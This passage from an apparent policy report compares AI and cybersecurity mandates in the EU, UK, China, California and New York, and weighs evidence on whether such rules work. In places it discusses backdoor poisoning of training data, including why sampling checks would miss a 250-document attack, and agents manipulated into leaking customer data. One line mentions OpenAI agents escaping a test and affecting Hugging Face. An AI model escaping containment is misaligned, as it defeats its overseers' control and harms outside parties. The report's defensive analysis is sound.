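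The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, order a recall or impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Four months of enforcement is too short to show how strictly officials will interpret "adequate".

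### EU cybersecurity law that also covers AI

Two general cybersecurity laws apply to many more companies than the AI Act's security articles do. The NIS2 directive covers organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health, water, food and digital services. It generally exempts those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover. Covered organisations must manage risks to all the computer systems they rely on, through measures such as access control, supplier security and staff training. An AI agent connected to a hospital's records is part of those systems, so the hospital must secure it even though NIS2 has no rules specific to AI agents.

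After a significant incident, the organisation has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller report. Its directors must approve the security measures and can be personally liable. For the most important organisations, fines can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

The main weakness of NIS2 has been slow adoption. It is a directive, so each member state has to pass its own law to apply it. The deadline was October 2024, but in May 2025 the Commission was still pursuing 19 of the 27 for failing to report that they had fully written it into national law.

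Banks in the EU follow a separate regulation, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. If an outside technology service supports a critical function, the contract must give the bank the right to inspect and audit the supplier. A small bank in the United States would have to negotiate for that right.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers companies that make or sell products with digital parts, from smart doorbells to office software. Manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, which is more realistic than the "zero vulnerabilities" that Lineaje's chief executive wanted. They must also provide security updates and keep a software bill of materials. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

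Most duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act start on 11 December 2027, but manufacturers of connected products have had reporting duties since 11 September 2026 (security consultant Daryl Flack, *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze*, 2026). A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to warn the authorities.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an AI application that a business installs on its own computers would normally count as a product, but a chatbot that runs only on the vendor's website usually would not. Much commercial AI therefore falls outside the Act, although NIS2 may cover the cloud company that hosts it.

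### The United Kingdom's voluntary standard

The UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles run from design to the disposal of old data and models, and they apply to ordinary AI systems as well as frontier models.

The code is unusually specific for a voluntary text. Under the code, developers who train on public data should record its source, including the web address and date, because people tend to discover poisoning only after training. They should also publish hashes of the model components they share, so that a buyer can check the files. Organisations that run an AI system should log its activity and check for unusual behaviour. Our bank could use the code as a checklist for its agent without any change in the law.

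The government took the code to ETSI, a European standards body whose members include companies, governments and researchers. In April 2025 ETSI (2025) issued a technical specification with the same 13 principles, divided into 72 more detailed ones. In December it published a full European standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards organisations voted to approve it, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*. The trade association techUK notes that the standard also builds on earlier guidelines from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US agency CISA.

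The vote gave EN 304 223 more authority but did not oblige companies to follow it. Estonia's standards body, EVS, lists "None" under directives and regulations for the standard in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The EU asked two other organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act. Once the EU formally cites one of those standards, a company that follows it can presume that it meets the matching legal duty. Following EN 304 223 may be good preparation for Article 15 of the Act, but it doesn't create that presumption. A customer could still make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

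### The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

British ministers have become less willing to rely on voluntary codes. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend the UK's cybersecurity rules for essential services to data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, businesses that control large electrical loads and "critical suppliers", according to Kennedys' *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)*. Regulators would decide which suppliers are critical, and those suppliers would then have compulsory security duties, according to a UK government factsheet. An AI developer could be designated a critical supplier if enough hospitals or water companies depended on its model.

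The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require companies to report a serious incident within 24 hours and give details within 72, as in the EU. Data centres, managed service providers and some digital services would also have to tell the customers likely to be affected, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). As introduced, the bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. In *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, the law firm Travers Smith considers the bill narrower than the EU's NIS2 directive and less prescriptive about what companies must do.

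AI was a late addition to the bill. On 12 October 2026 the minister for AI, Narayan, told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill could deal with AI-enabled attacks and loss of control, for instance through near-miss reporting (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A week later the government tabled an amendment that was meant to help officials learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Further regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

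Critics thought the amendment gave ministers too much power. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Leaving the details to later regulations strengthens this objection, since Parliament would be approving a power before seeing how ministers will use it. The government argues that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules in a statute. The amendment's reach over foreign companies is less unusual, because the EU's AI Act also covers foreign companies that sell in its market.

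The bill was close to passing by early December. The Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take it up again on 7 December. But most of its duties depend on further regulations, and Compliance Hub (2026) did not expect those duties to have much effect before about 2028.

Ministers have also promised a consultation in 2027 on who should bear the cost of breaches caused by insecure technology, according to *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026). The promise was a single bullet point in the 166-page October budget, and it was unclear whether the government wanted new grounds for lawsuits, legal duties for vendors or both.

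### China's checks on training data

China has gone furthest in making data-centric controls compulsory. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer it to the public to use training data from lawful sources and improve the data's quality. Services that could influence public opinion, which in practice include the main chatbots, must also pass a security assessment and register with the cyberspace authorities.

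A technical document issued in February 2024 explains what assessors look for. It was officially a reference, but regulators used it to judge applications, so companies had little choice about following it. A national standard with much the same approach replaced it in November 2025. Under the 2024 text, a provider must do the following.

1. Sample each source before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful.
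2. Check the data again after collecting it, using the same limit.
3. Keep proof of origin, such as a licence for open data, a contract for purchased data or records of its own collection.
4. Have people review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole training set, of which at least 96% must be acceptable.
5. Check at least another 10% of the data with software, of which at least 98% must be acceptable.

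The third step resembles the provenance records that the NSA and its partners recommend. The other steps mostly concern content. "Illegal or harmful" content includes calls to overthrow the state as well as pornography and gambling, so a foreign news archive could fail for political reasons even if nobody had tampered with it.

The sampling rules would also do little to detect deliberate poisoning. Suppose a developer has a billion documents and an attacker has planted 250 of them, the number that was enough to install a simple backdoor in the 2025 experiments by Anthropic and its partners. The expected number of poisoned documents in a random sample of 4,000 is:

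4,000 × 250 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.001

The human reviewers would therefore have about a one in a thousand chance of seeing even one poisoned document. Even if they saw and recognised one, the data could still pass, because the rule allows up to 160 bad items in 4,000. The software check covers far more documents, but it screens for banned words and topics, which a backdoor need not contain. Proof of origin would be more useful, because it could help investigators trace a bad source.

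Local regulators review applications before the national authority decides, and they can test the service themselves. A company that breaks the rules may have to suspend its service. Since January 2026, China's Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the most serious cases, but losing permission to operate would usually be a greater threat to a chatbot company.

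The measures don't cover AI that a company uses only internally. A retailer that offers the public a chatbot built on an already approved model usually goes through a simpler registration. The model's developer carries out the expensive checks on training data, which is sensible because the retailer never sees the data.

### Frontier laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The plan must describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering by outsiders or their own staff, and how they take account of national and international standards. A developer that does not follow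 NIST or ETSI standards must therefore still address the use of standards in its plan.

Like President Biden's reporting rule, SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. But a published plan gives the state attorney general a definite standard for judging the company's conduct. In its case against OpenAI, California has to rely partly on general assurances instead. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

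Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, or if the incident falls under another part of the definition, such as harm from a catastrophic risk. If a foreign spy stole a developer's most dangerous unreleased model, the developer could have no immediate duty under SB 53 to tell the state.

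New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments brought it close to SB 53. It uses the same computation and revenue thresholds and requires developers to publish a similar plan. Developers will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

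These laws resemble the EU code, so complying with both takes less work. A sample safety framework from METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, marks which passages are based on the code and which on SB 53. A developer can write one document for the EU and California if it meets the stricter requirement wherever the two differ.

Neither state law covers our bank, but New York has a separate cybersecurity regulation for banks and insurers, under the same Department of Financial Services. It requires them to limit each user's access to non-public information to what their job requires. If our bank had a New York charter, it would already have a legal duty to apply this form of least privilege and to report a serious breach to the department within 72 hours.

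### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration wants a single national policy on AI in place of different state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, and sought to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. He asked officials to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws.

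An executive order cannot repeal SB 53. The Constitution lets federal law override state law, but this takes a federal statute, a valid regulation issued under a statute, or a court ruling that the state has exceeded its powers. Until one of these exists, developers have to comply with SB 53.

The effect of an override would depend on what replaced the state laws. If Congress adopted a federal reporting duty for frontier developers, companies would fill in one form and every state would benefit. If it only banned state rules, developers would lose their main AI-specific security duties in the United States, apart from those in government contracts. SB 53 already lets California's emergency services office accept reports made under a federal scheme that is at least as strict.

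### RAND's five security levels

The EU code and the state laws let developers decide which attackers they should be able to stop. In its 2024 report on securing AI model weights, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, the research organisation RAND proposed a scale of security levels (SLs) for this. Each level corresponds to the strongest kind of attacker that a developer could probably keep from stealing the weights.

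| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A few days and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A skilled professional hacker | Several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people, several months and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency in a routine operation | A hundred people, a year and up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading state agency in a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion |

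The levels are useful because they define "adequate" security in a way that a tester can check. An SL3 developer should expect a gang to bribe an engineer, so no employee should be able to copy the weights alone. The developer can also limit how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them in 33 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second but would need 23 days at 1 megabyte per second, which gives the security team more time to notice.

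An earlier version of METR's sample framework required at least SL3. A draft of the EU code also set SL3 as its minimum, but the final text lets each developer define its own security goal, which makes the code easier to sign and harder to enforce. RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable and would need help from national security agencies, so a law requiring it immediately would in practice have banned the most valuable models.

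The scale measures only how well a developer protects its weights from theft. It is irrelevant to a model anyone can download, and it does not measure protection against poisoned data or manipulated agents. Our bank's vendor could reach SL4 and still supply a model a customer can trick into disclosing a balance.

### Which laws reach ordinary businesses

| Law or standard | Which firms | Main security duty | Who checks | Maximum penalty | In force |
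|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Resist poisoning, manipulation and leaks | The provider, then national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the largest models | Adequate protection of the model and its infrastructure | The AI Office | €15 million or 3% | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
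| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large firms in 18 sectors | Manage risks and report incidents | National authorities | €10 million or 2% | October 2024, where countries have adopted it |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers and sellers of digital products | Fix flaws and report attacks | National authorities | €15 million or 2.5% | Reporting since September 2026; the rest in December 2027 |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Any firm that chooses to follow them | 13 principles | Nobody | None | Voluntary since 2025 |
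| UK bill | Essential services and key suppliers | Manage risks and report incidents | Sector regulators | £17 million or 4% | Not yet law |
| China's generative AI rules | Public AI services | Check and document training data | Cyberspace authorities | Suspension; 10 million yuan | August 2023 |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a security plan | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
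| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar, with faster reporting | Financial Services department and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Due January 2027 |

EU law imposes security duties on ordinary businesses as well as AI developers, mostly through laws that are not about AI. A furniture maker with 200 employees may come under NIS2 if it also makes electrical equipment, but a small furniture shop would not. The shop still has to follow the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which since 2018 has required almost every business to keep personal data appropriately secure. If the shop's chatbot can read customers' addresses and orders, the shop must protect that data, regardless of when the AI Act's rules take effect. The UK kept the same duty after it left the EU.

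The AI Act requires little of the shop beyond supporting its staff in learning to use AI competently. The chatbot's provider must ensure that customers know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. The Cyber Resilience Act will help the shop indirectly by making the software it installs more secure. The manufacturer, which can repair flaws, will bear most of the cost.

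## What is known about whether security mandates work

AI security mandates are too new for anyone to have measured whether they prevent attacks. California's and the EU's rules for frontier developers have been enforceable for less than a year. The closest evidence comes from ordinary cybersecurity, where governments have long used patch deadlines, certificates and contract clauses. Most of it concerns compliance, with very little on whether organisations suffered fewer attacks.

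### Patch deadlines

In November 2021 CISA started a public catalogue of software flaws that attackers were already using, and ordered civilian federal agencies to fix each one by a set date. Since early 2022 the usual deadline has been three weeks. Companies have no duty to follow the catalogue, so researchers can compare organisations that face a deadline with those that don't.

*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) compares how often federal agencies and other organisations fixed catalogued flaws by the deadline. It was written for Bitsight, a company that scans the internet and sells security data. The study covered 1.4 million organisations in 2023 and looked for 195 of the flaws, about a fifth of the catalogue. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, federal agencies fixed 53.6% in time and everyone else fixed 34.2%. Across all deadlines, agencies were 63% more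 likely to finish in time, an average gap of about 15 percentage points. If the mandate explained the whole gap, it would account for about 15 extra on-time repairs per 100 flaws.

Edwards used survival analysis, a method from medical research that can include cases whose outcome is unknown. Suppose ten organisations have a flaw and four fix it on day 7, leaving 60% of the flaws open. On day 10, the scanner can no longer observe one of the other six organisations. Two of the remaining five fix the flaw on day 21, so the estimated share still open is 0.6 × 3/5 = 36%, which means an estimated 64% met a three-week deadline. Counting the missing organisation as fixed would give 70%, and counting it as unfixed would give 60%.

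The method does not remove other differences between federal agencies and the comparison group. Larger organisations fixed catalogued flaws faster, and most federal agencies are large, while the comparison group includes many small firms. CISA also gives agencies scanning tools and probably chooses flaws for the catalogue with agencies' software in mind. The data cover only 2023, so they cannot show whether agencies were already faster before the directive. State and local governments, which the directive does not bind, seem to have been slow, so being a public body probably does not explain why federal agencies were faster. But state and local governments also tend to have less money than federal agencies.

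There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because many companies use the catalogue voluntarily. This narrows the gap between them and the organisations covered by the mandate, and could make the mandate look less effective than it is. Organisations of all kinds took a median of 174 days to fix catalogued flaws and 621 days to fix others, partly because nearly 60% of the catalogued flaws in the sample were critical, compared with 30% of the rest. Organisations still fixed critical flaws 2.6 times faster when they were catalogued, but there was almost no difference for medium-severity flaws. A public list may therefore help even when organisations don't have to follow it, although news of an attack also prompts them to patch.

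CISA reports that agencies have made millions of repairs since the directive began, but there is no comparison group to show how many of those repairs they would have made anyway.

Meeting a deadline may also protect less than it used to. Abbasi examined four years of data for Qualys, which sells tools for managing software flaws, in *Analysis of one billion CISA KEV remediation records*. According to a summary on daily.dev, the share of critical flaws still open after seven days rose from 56% to 63% across 10,000 organisations, even though their security teams were closing 6.5 times as many repair requests. On average, attackers began using the critical flaws a week before a patch existed. A patch deadline cannot prevent those first attacks, but it can limit later ones.

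The three-day limit in CISA's June 2026 directive responds to this faster pace, but there are no results yet. Agencies have 180 days to meet the new deadlines, according to *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026). That period ends on 7 December.

### Federal agencies that missed their deadlines

Agencies did much worse on another binding directive, which required them to adopt secure settings for cloud software by June 2025. Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, reported that 88 of 102 agencies had not adopted all the required settings by the deadline. In February 2026, 78 agencies still had not done so. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general concluded that CISA lacks the authority to make agencies comply fully and on time.

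These figures look much worse than Bitsight's partly because Bitsight counted individual flaws, while the inspector general counted an agency as non-compliant if it missed a single setting. An agency with an independent 90% chance of adopting each of 20 settings would adopt all 20 only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Still, the missing settings included basic ones, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

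Auditors found a similar pattern in operational technology, such as the computers that run heating systems, laboratory machines and water pumps. In December 2023 the White House budget office told agencies to list all their networked devices of this kind by September 2024. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, checked 22 of them two years after the deadline (*Internet of Things*, 2026).

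| Requirement | Agencies that met it, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Create an inventory | 15 |
| Keep it up to date | 11 |
| Include all the required details for each device | 10 |
| All three | 7 |

Agencies had made some progress since late 2024, when only three had finished their inventories, according to MeriTalk. The agencies blamed the delays on technical obstacles, lack of resources and competing priorities. GAO also faulted the budget office for not issuing updated instructions for the 2026 fiscal year, which left agencies without a clear timetable.

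In October a coalition of security firms and infrastructure operators responded to the findings by asking CISA for a binding directive on operational technology. Starks reported that the coalition wanted each agency to name one official responsible for these systems, because neither the technology office nor the building managers are clearly responsible for them. That would fix a real problem, but the coalition did not claim that such a directive would have stopped the summer's attacks on water utilities, and CISA could not have imposed one on the utilities.

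Agencies are behind on preparing their encryption for quantum computers. FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026) reported that none of 24 audited agencies had fully adopted the practices GAO selected.

None of these audits included organisations without the duty, so they can't show that the mandates had no effect. They do show that even the organisations the government controls most directly often leave the work unfinished when a legal duty has a deadline but no penalty.

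### What defence contractors promised

Defence contractors face stronger pressure to comply because they can lose money in court for making false claims about their security. But for years the Pentagon rarely checked whether they had met the 110 requirements in NIST 800-171.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) examined whether contractors were keeping this information secure. The auditors chose 26 of 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, then dropped 17, mostly because the contract had ended or the contractor did not hold the protected information on its own systems. Among the remaining nine, they found deficiencies including weak passwords, unpatched flaws and, most important for AI agents, failures to limit access to what each user's job required.

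The Pentagon's contracting offices did not verify compliance before awarding contracts. They also did not always know which contractors held protected information, so they could not always check how well those contractors protected it.

Later audits had similar findings. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) combines five audits of 29 contractors between 2018 and 2023. Four audits found contractors that did not enforce strong passwords or two-factor authentication, and four found contractors that were slow to find or fix security flaws. One audit, on the protection of AI data and technology, covered only two contractors but led to 14 recommendations. Twenty-four recommendations from the five audits were still open in October 2023, some after four years.

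These audits are good evidence that promises and practice differed, but they cannot show how often. The 2019 sample was hand-picked, so it cannot be used to estimate the share of all contractors with deficiencies. If nine contractors chosen at random had all had deficiencies, the auditors could have said with 95% confidence that at least 72% of all contractors had them (0.05^(1/9) ≈ 0.72).

A deficiency also doesn't always mean the contractor made a false claim, because the rules let contractors plan to meet a requirement later. Nobody can tell how much worse these contractors' security would have been without the clause, because there is no comparison group of similar companies outside the rules.

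Outside assessors were supposed to close the gap, but vetting the assessors also proved difficult. *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (Reuters, January 2026) described an audit that found the Pentagon had not properly ensured that assessment firms met all the requirements before authorising them. Six months later the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments, so it lost the chance to learn whether they improved security.

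### Cyber Essentials

The UK has a longer record with certification through Cyber Essentials, a scheme launched in 2014 that covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, user access, protection against malicious software, and updates. An assessor reviews a company's answers to a questionnaire and, if the company pays for the higher level, also tests its systems. The certificate lasts a year. The scheme is voluntary for most companies, but the government requires it for some contracts.

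Organisations certified under the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme made 80% fewer insurance claims than uncertified organisations with the same policy, according to 2022 data cited in *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned. By October 2024 a minister was citing a figure of 92% and had concluded that the scheme was working, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*.

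The weakness of this comparison is that careful companies are more likely to get a certificate. Suppose careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless firms have a 10% chance. If the certificate itself does nothing, but 90% of certified firms and only 10% of the others are careful, the claim rates are:

- certified: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%
- not certified: 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%

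In this example, certified firms would make 79% fewer claims even though the certificate had no effect. The example produces a gap that large only by assuming extreme differences between the firms, so the scheme probably explains some of the real gap, but the published percentages do not show how much.

The official evaluation surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never had a certificate, but did not match the two groups in detail. It asked about attitudes rather than counting attacks, because attacks are infrequent and companies may hide them. Of the certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But confidence is a poor measure of protection, because the uncertified organisations were about as confident in their own understanding of security, which the researchers attributed partly to overconfidence.

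The two samples had their own problems. Certification companies, which earn money from the scheme, passed the survey on to their customers. For the other sample, interviewers phoned 8,845 organisations to get 491 responses. Certificate holders also thought they would very likely have adopted the controls without the scheme, which suggests that many were already careful.

There is better evidence that the five controls work when companies apply them. In a 2015 study cited by the evaluation, the controls dealt with 99% of 200 flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet. In a 2019 study of 137 flaws found across 20 small and medium-sized firms, the controls fully dealt with 69% and partly with another 29%. Both studies assessed the controls rather than certification, which adds value only if it makes a company adopt or maintain them.

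The most useful finding for mandates is that 35% of certificate holders first joined mainly because government contracts required it, not simply out of caution. Comparing these firms' insurance claims with those of similar contractors before the requirement would give better evidence of whether compulsion works than the 80% figure does.

Voluntary adoption of the scheme has been low. By February 2024 about 31,000 organisations held a certificate, fewer than 1% of those eligible. The share was 31% among large businesses and 0.2% among those with fewer than ten staff. Small firms can still pose a risk to the larger ones they supply, and a firm deciding for itself whether to get certified doesn't take all of that harm into account.

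### Costs and rushed patches

The Pentagon's figures support small contractors' complaint that certification costs them disproportionately more. In its 2024 rule, it estimated that an outside assessment at the middle level would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. That is roughly $5,200 per employee for a firm of 20 and $59 for a firm of 2,000. The estimate left out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, which the Pentagon assumed contractors had already paid, although the audits suggest that many had not.

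Cyber Essentials is far cheaper. In 2024 basic certification cost between about £300 and £600 a year before tax, depending on the organisation's size. Assessing five controls costs less than assessing 110 requirements, but it gives customers less information about an organisation's security. Our community bank could easily afford the British fee, but $105,000 would be a serious expense for a bank with two or three technical staff.

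Faster patching also carries risks. Colleen Ferranti of the FBI said in September that organisations could no longer patch quarterly and had to patch continuously (Starks, 2026, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*). But a patch can break the system it is meant to protect, and a team with three days to install it has less time to test it.

In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to urgent patching of flaws that AI had found, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. The NSA's outage is one reported case of harm from rushed patching, but it is not evidence against CISA's deadlines,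 which do not apply to national security systems.

### What carries over to AI

Patching is unusually easy to regulate. It is finished once a computer runs the repaired version, and an outsider such as Bitsight can often check this by scanning the computer. Most AI security controls have no clear finishing point, can't easily be checked from outside, or both.

| Control | When is it finished? | What can an outsider check? |
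|---|---|---|
| Patching | When the repaired version is running | Often the version, from outside |
| Listing AI agents | Never for long, because staff keep adding them | Whether the list matches a search of the systems |
| Least privilege | Only until an agent's task changes | Permissions, with access to the company's systems |
| Data provenance | When every item has a record, though the records may be wrong | Hashes and signatures, but not whether the data is harmless |
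| Monitoring | Never | Whether logs exist and, with more effort, whether anyone acts on them |

Monitoring is already hard to enforce in ordinary cloud systems. GAO audited eight federal cloud systems and found that agencies fully performed continuous monitoring for only three. Most had a plan but did not always review what the provider sent them. A rule requiring our bank to log its agent's actions could fail in the same way if the logs were complete but nobody read them.

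The evidence on self-attestation probably applies best to AI, because it concerns how companies behave when nobody checks their answers. If contractors struggled to report accurately on passwords, they are unlikely to do better on the origin of a billion training documents, which even an honest company may not know. Agencies took years to inventory their physical devices, and AI agents may be harder to track because an employee can create one in an afternoon.

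The 15-point improvement in patching that Bitsight found does not show how much a rule would reduce attacks on AI agents, which often exploit weaknesses that no patch fixes.

### How to measure an AI security mandate

A government could learn much more by introducing a mandate in stages. Suppose state regulators require banks to limit each AI agent's access and review its logs. Half the banks, chosen by lottery, start in the first year, and the rest start a year later. Because the order is random, careful banks should be spread evenly between the groups.

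Hired testers try to make each bank's agent disclose another customer's record, once before the rule begins and again at the end of the first year. They use the same methods on every bank, without knowing which group the bank is in. The invented results below show the share of banks where the testers succeed.

| Group | Before | After one year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the first year | 40% | 22% | −18 points |
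| Rule a year later | 38% | 32% | −6 points |

Agents improved at banks without the rule too, perhaps because vendors released better software. Subtracting that change gives the estimated effect of the mandate:

(22 − 40) − (32 − 38) = −12 percentage points

Tests are a better main measure than real breaches because breaches are rare. If 2% of banks suffered a serious leak each year and the rule halved that, a simple comparison would need about 2,300 banks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is more in total than there are in the United States. Detecting a fall in the share of test attacks that succeed from 40% to 28% would take about 240 banks in each group. Regulators should still record real leaks, since a bank can learn to pass the tests without becoming much safer. They should also record compliance costs and any outages.

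Some problems would remain even with the lottery. Many small banks rent the same software, so a vendor that improves its security for the first group may also protect the second, making the rule look less effective than it is. Regulators could reduce this by placing all of a vendor's customers in the same group, but they would then need many more banks. Some banks in the second group would also prepare early. If the rule made banks report more incidents, reported leaks could rise while actual leaks fell, which is another reason to rely on outside testers.

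Using a lottery to decide which industries must comply first, such as banks before hospitals, would be simpler to run, but the results would be harder to interpret because there are few industries and they differ in many ways. The EU will unintentionally create a rough version of this staggered rollout, because its security duties for high-risk AI will apply to stand-alone systems eight months before they apply to AI built into products. Researchers who want to use that gap will need to start testing both kinds of system before December 2027.

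## The arguments for and against compulsory standards

Earlier mandates provide too little evidence to settle whether governments should make AI security standards compulsory, so both sides rely heavily on reasoning. The argument for compulsory standards has five premises.

1. A security failure at one company harms others.
2. Companies therefore spend too little on security.
3. Following the standards reduces the harm.
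4. More companies follow the standards when they have to.
5. The gain exceeds the cost, and no milder measure would do as well.

If any one of these is false for some kind of company, the argument fails for that kind of company.

### Harm to other people

The first premise is hard to deny. Our community bank's customers did not choose the AI agent's permissions, but they would suffer if the agent leaked their balances. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped.

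An economist might object that businesses accept much of this harm as part of a bargain. A business that buys an AI system can inspect it, ask for better contract terms or pay more for a safer product. If it accepts a weak system at a low price, it has agreed to bear some of the risk. This argument fits a large company with several competing suppliers fairly well, but not our bank, which cannot examine its vendor's training data and has little power over the contract. It doesn't apply at all to outsiders such as Hugging Face.

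Most companies can harm others, but how much harm they can do varies enormously. A furniture shop whose chatbot can only quote opening hours could do hardly any.

### How much a company spends by itself

In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of how much a company should spend on security, which makes the claim about underspending exact. Let z be a firm's spending in millions of dollars, and suppose its chance of a serious breach is:

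p(z) = 0.5 ÷ (1 + z)

A firm that spends nothing has a 50% chance of a breach. The first million cuts this to 25% and the second to about 17%, so each million buys less than the one before. If a breach would cost the firm $10 million, its expected total cost is its spending plus its expected loss:

z + 10 × 0.5 ÷ (1 + z) = z + 5 ÷ (1 + z)

This cost is lowest when one more dollar of spending saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, which is where the derivative is zero:

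1 − 5 ÷ (1 + z)² = 0, so 1 + z = √5 and z ≈ 1.24

The firm spends about $1.24 million. Now suppose the same breach would also cost other people $30 million. The total loss is $40 million, so the cost to everyone is z + 20 ÷ (1 + z), which is lowest when:

1 − 20 ÷ (1 + z)² = 0, so 1 + z = √20 and z ≈ 3.47

| Spending ($ million) | Chance of breach | Firm's expected loss | Others' expected loss | Total, with spending |
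|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.00 | 15.00 | 20.00 |
| 1.24 | 22.4% | 2.24 | 6.71 | 10.18 |
| 3.47 | 11.2% | 1.12 | 3.35 | 7.94 |

Spending the larger amount would leave the firm $1.12 million worse off on average and everyone else $3.35 million better off, a net gain of about $2.24 million. But a firm that considers only its own finances will not choose to spend the larger amount.

The result depends heavily on the harm to others. If they stood to lose $1 million instead of $30 million, the best spending would be about $1.35 million, and the extra security would be worth only about $5,300 more than it cost, which is less than the cost of a single audit. The gap also shrinks when a firm itself has a great deal to lose. By the same calculation, a developer that would lose $1 billion if its model were stolen would spend $21.4 million, and counting $30 million of harm to others would raise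 that by only about $300,000. Compulsion makes sense for such a developer only if the stolen model could do far more than $30 million of damage to others, as supporters of compulsion believe it could.

Gordon and Loeb's model makes several strong assumptions. It covers a single period, and every breach costs the same. The firm knows how much each dollar spent on security reduces its risk. It considers only its average loss, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $10 million like a certain loss of $100,000. Attackers do not react to the firm's defences, and other firms' security does not affect it.

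Later researchers relaxed some of these assumptions. Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, allowed for security equipment that lasts and gradually loses value. They found that this equipment costs less to use than the original model implies, so somewhat more spending is worthwhile. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, modelled attacks as coming in bursts. This seems realistic for AI, because a trick that works on one agent may work on every agent built on the same model.

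Lentso (2025) studied two connected firms. When each firm's risk added to the other's, both tended to spend too little on security and rely on the other's efforts, even after they had time to learn. This result depended on how the risks combined, so underspending is likely but not inevitable.

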